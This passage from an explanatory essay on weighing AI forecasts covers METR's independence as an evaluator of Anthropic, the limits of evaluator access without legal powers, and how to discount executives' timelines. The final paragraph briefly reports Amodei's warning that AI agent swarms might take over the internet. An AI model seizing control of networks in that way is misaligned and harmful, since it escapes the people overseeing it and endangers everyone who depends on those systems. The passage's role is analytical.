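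METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply try to please Anthropic. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, before the company invited it back. It is also unclear whether Anthropic liked the finding of a twofold speed-up, which makes the company look both powerful and dangerous. Anthropic's redactions are a harder problem, because readers must again rely on testimony for what they could have checked in public data.

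Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and Amodei compares such evaluators to the examiners regulators place in banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine anyone and can only publish or leave. A law that gave several evaluators a right of entry, and let someone other than the company decide what to black out, would make their reports much stronger evidence. Even then, the evaluators could only certify how fast a company was moving at the time, not whether the forecast for 2028 would come true.

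### What a reader can do

Readers can look for the measurement behind an assertion. OpenAI's success rates on real tasks, for instance, are more informative than its claim to have an automated "research intern". Readers can also ask who chose the measurement and whether the same people published any bad results.

Forecasters without any stake are rare. The next best are those who lose something whichever way they err, such as regular forecasters on Metaculus, whose scores drop if they are too cautious or too excited. Scoring works better for questions about next year than for those about 2040, which can't be scored for a long time.

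For everyone else, a speaker's record is a better guide than their job to how much to discount a prediction. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, or one to three times as long. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. Multiplying his range by one to three gives March 2027 to September 2029. This correction is crude, since Todd's pattern comes from other predictions, mostly over shorter periods, and some predictions never come true. Superforecasters had no stake in the outcome, but as a group they expected too little of AI, so their predictions should be corrected in the opposite direction.
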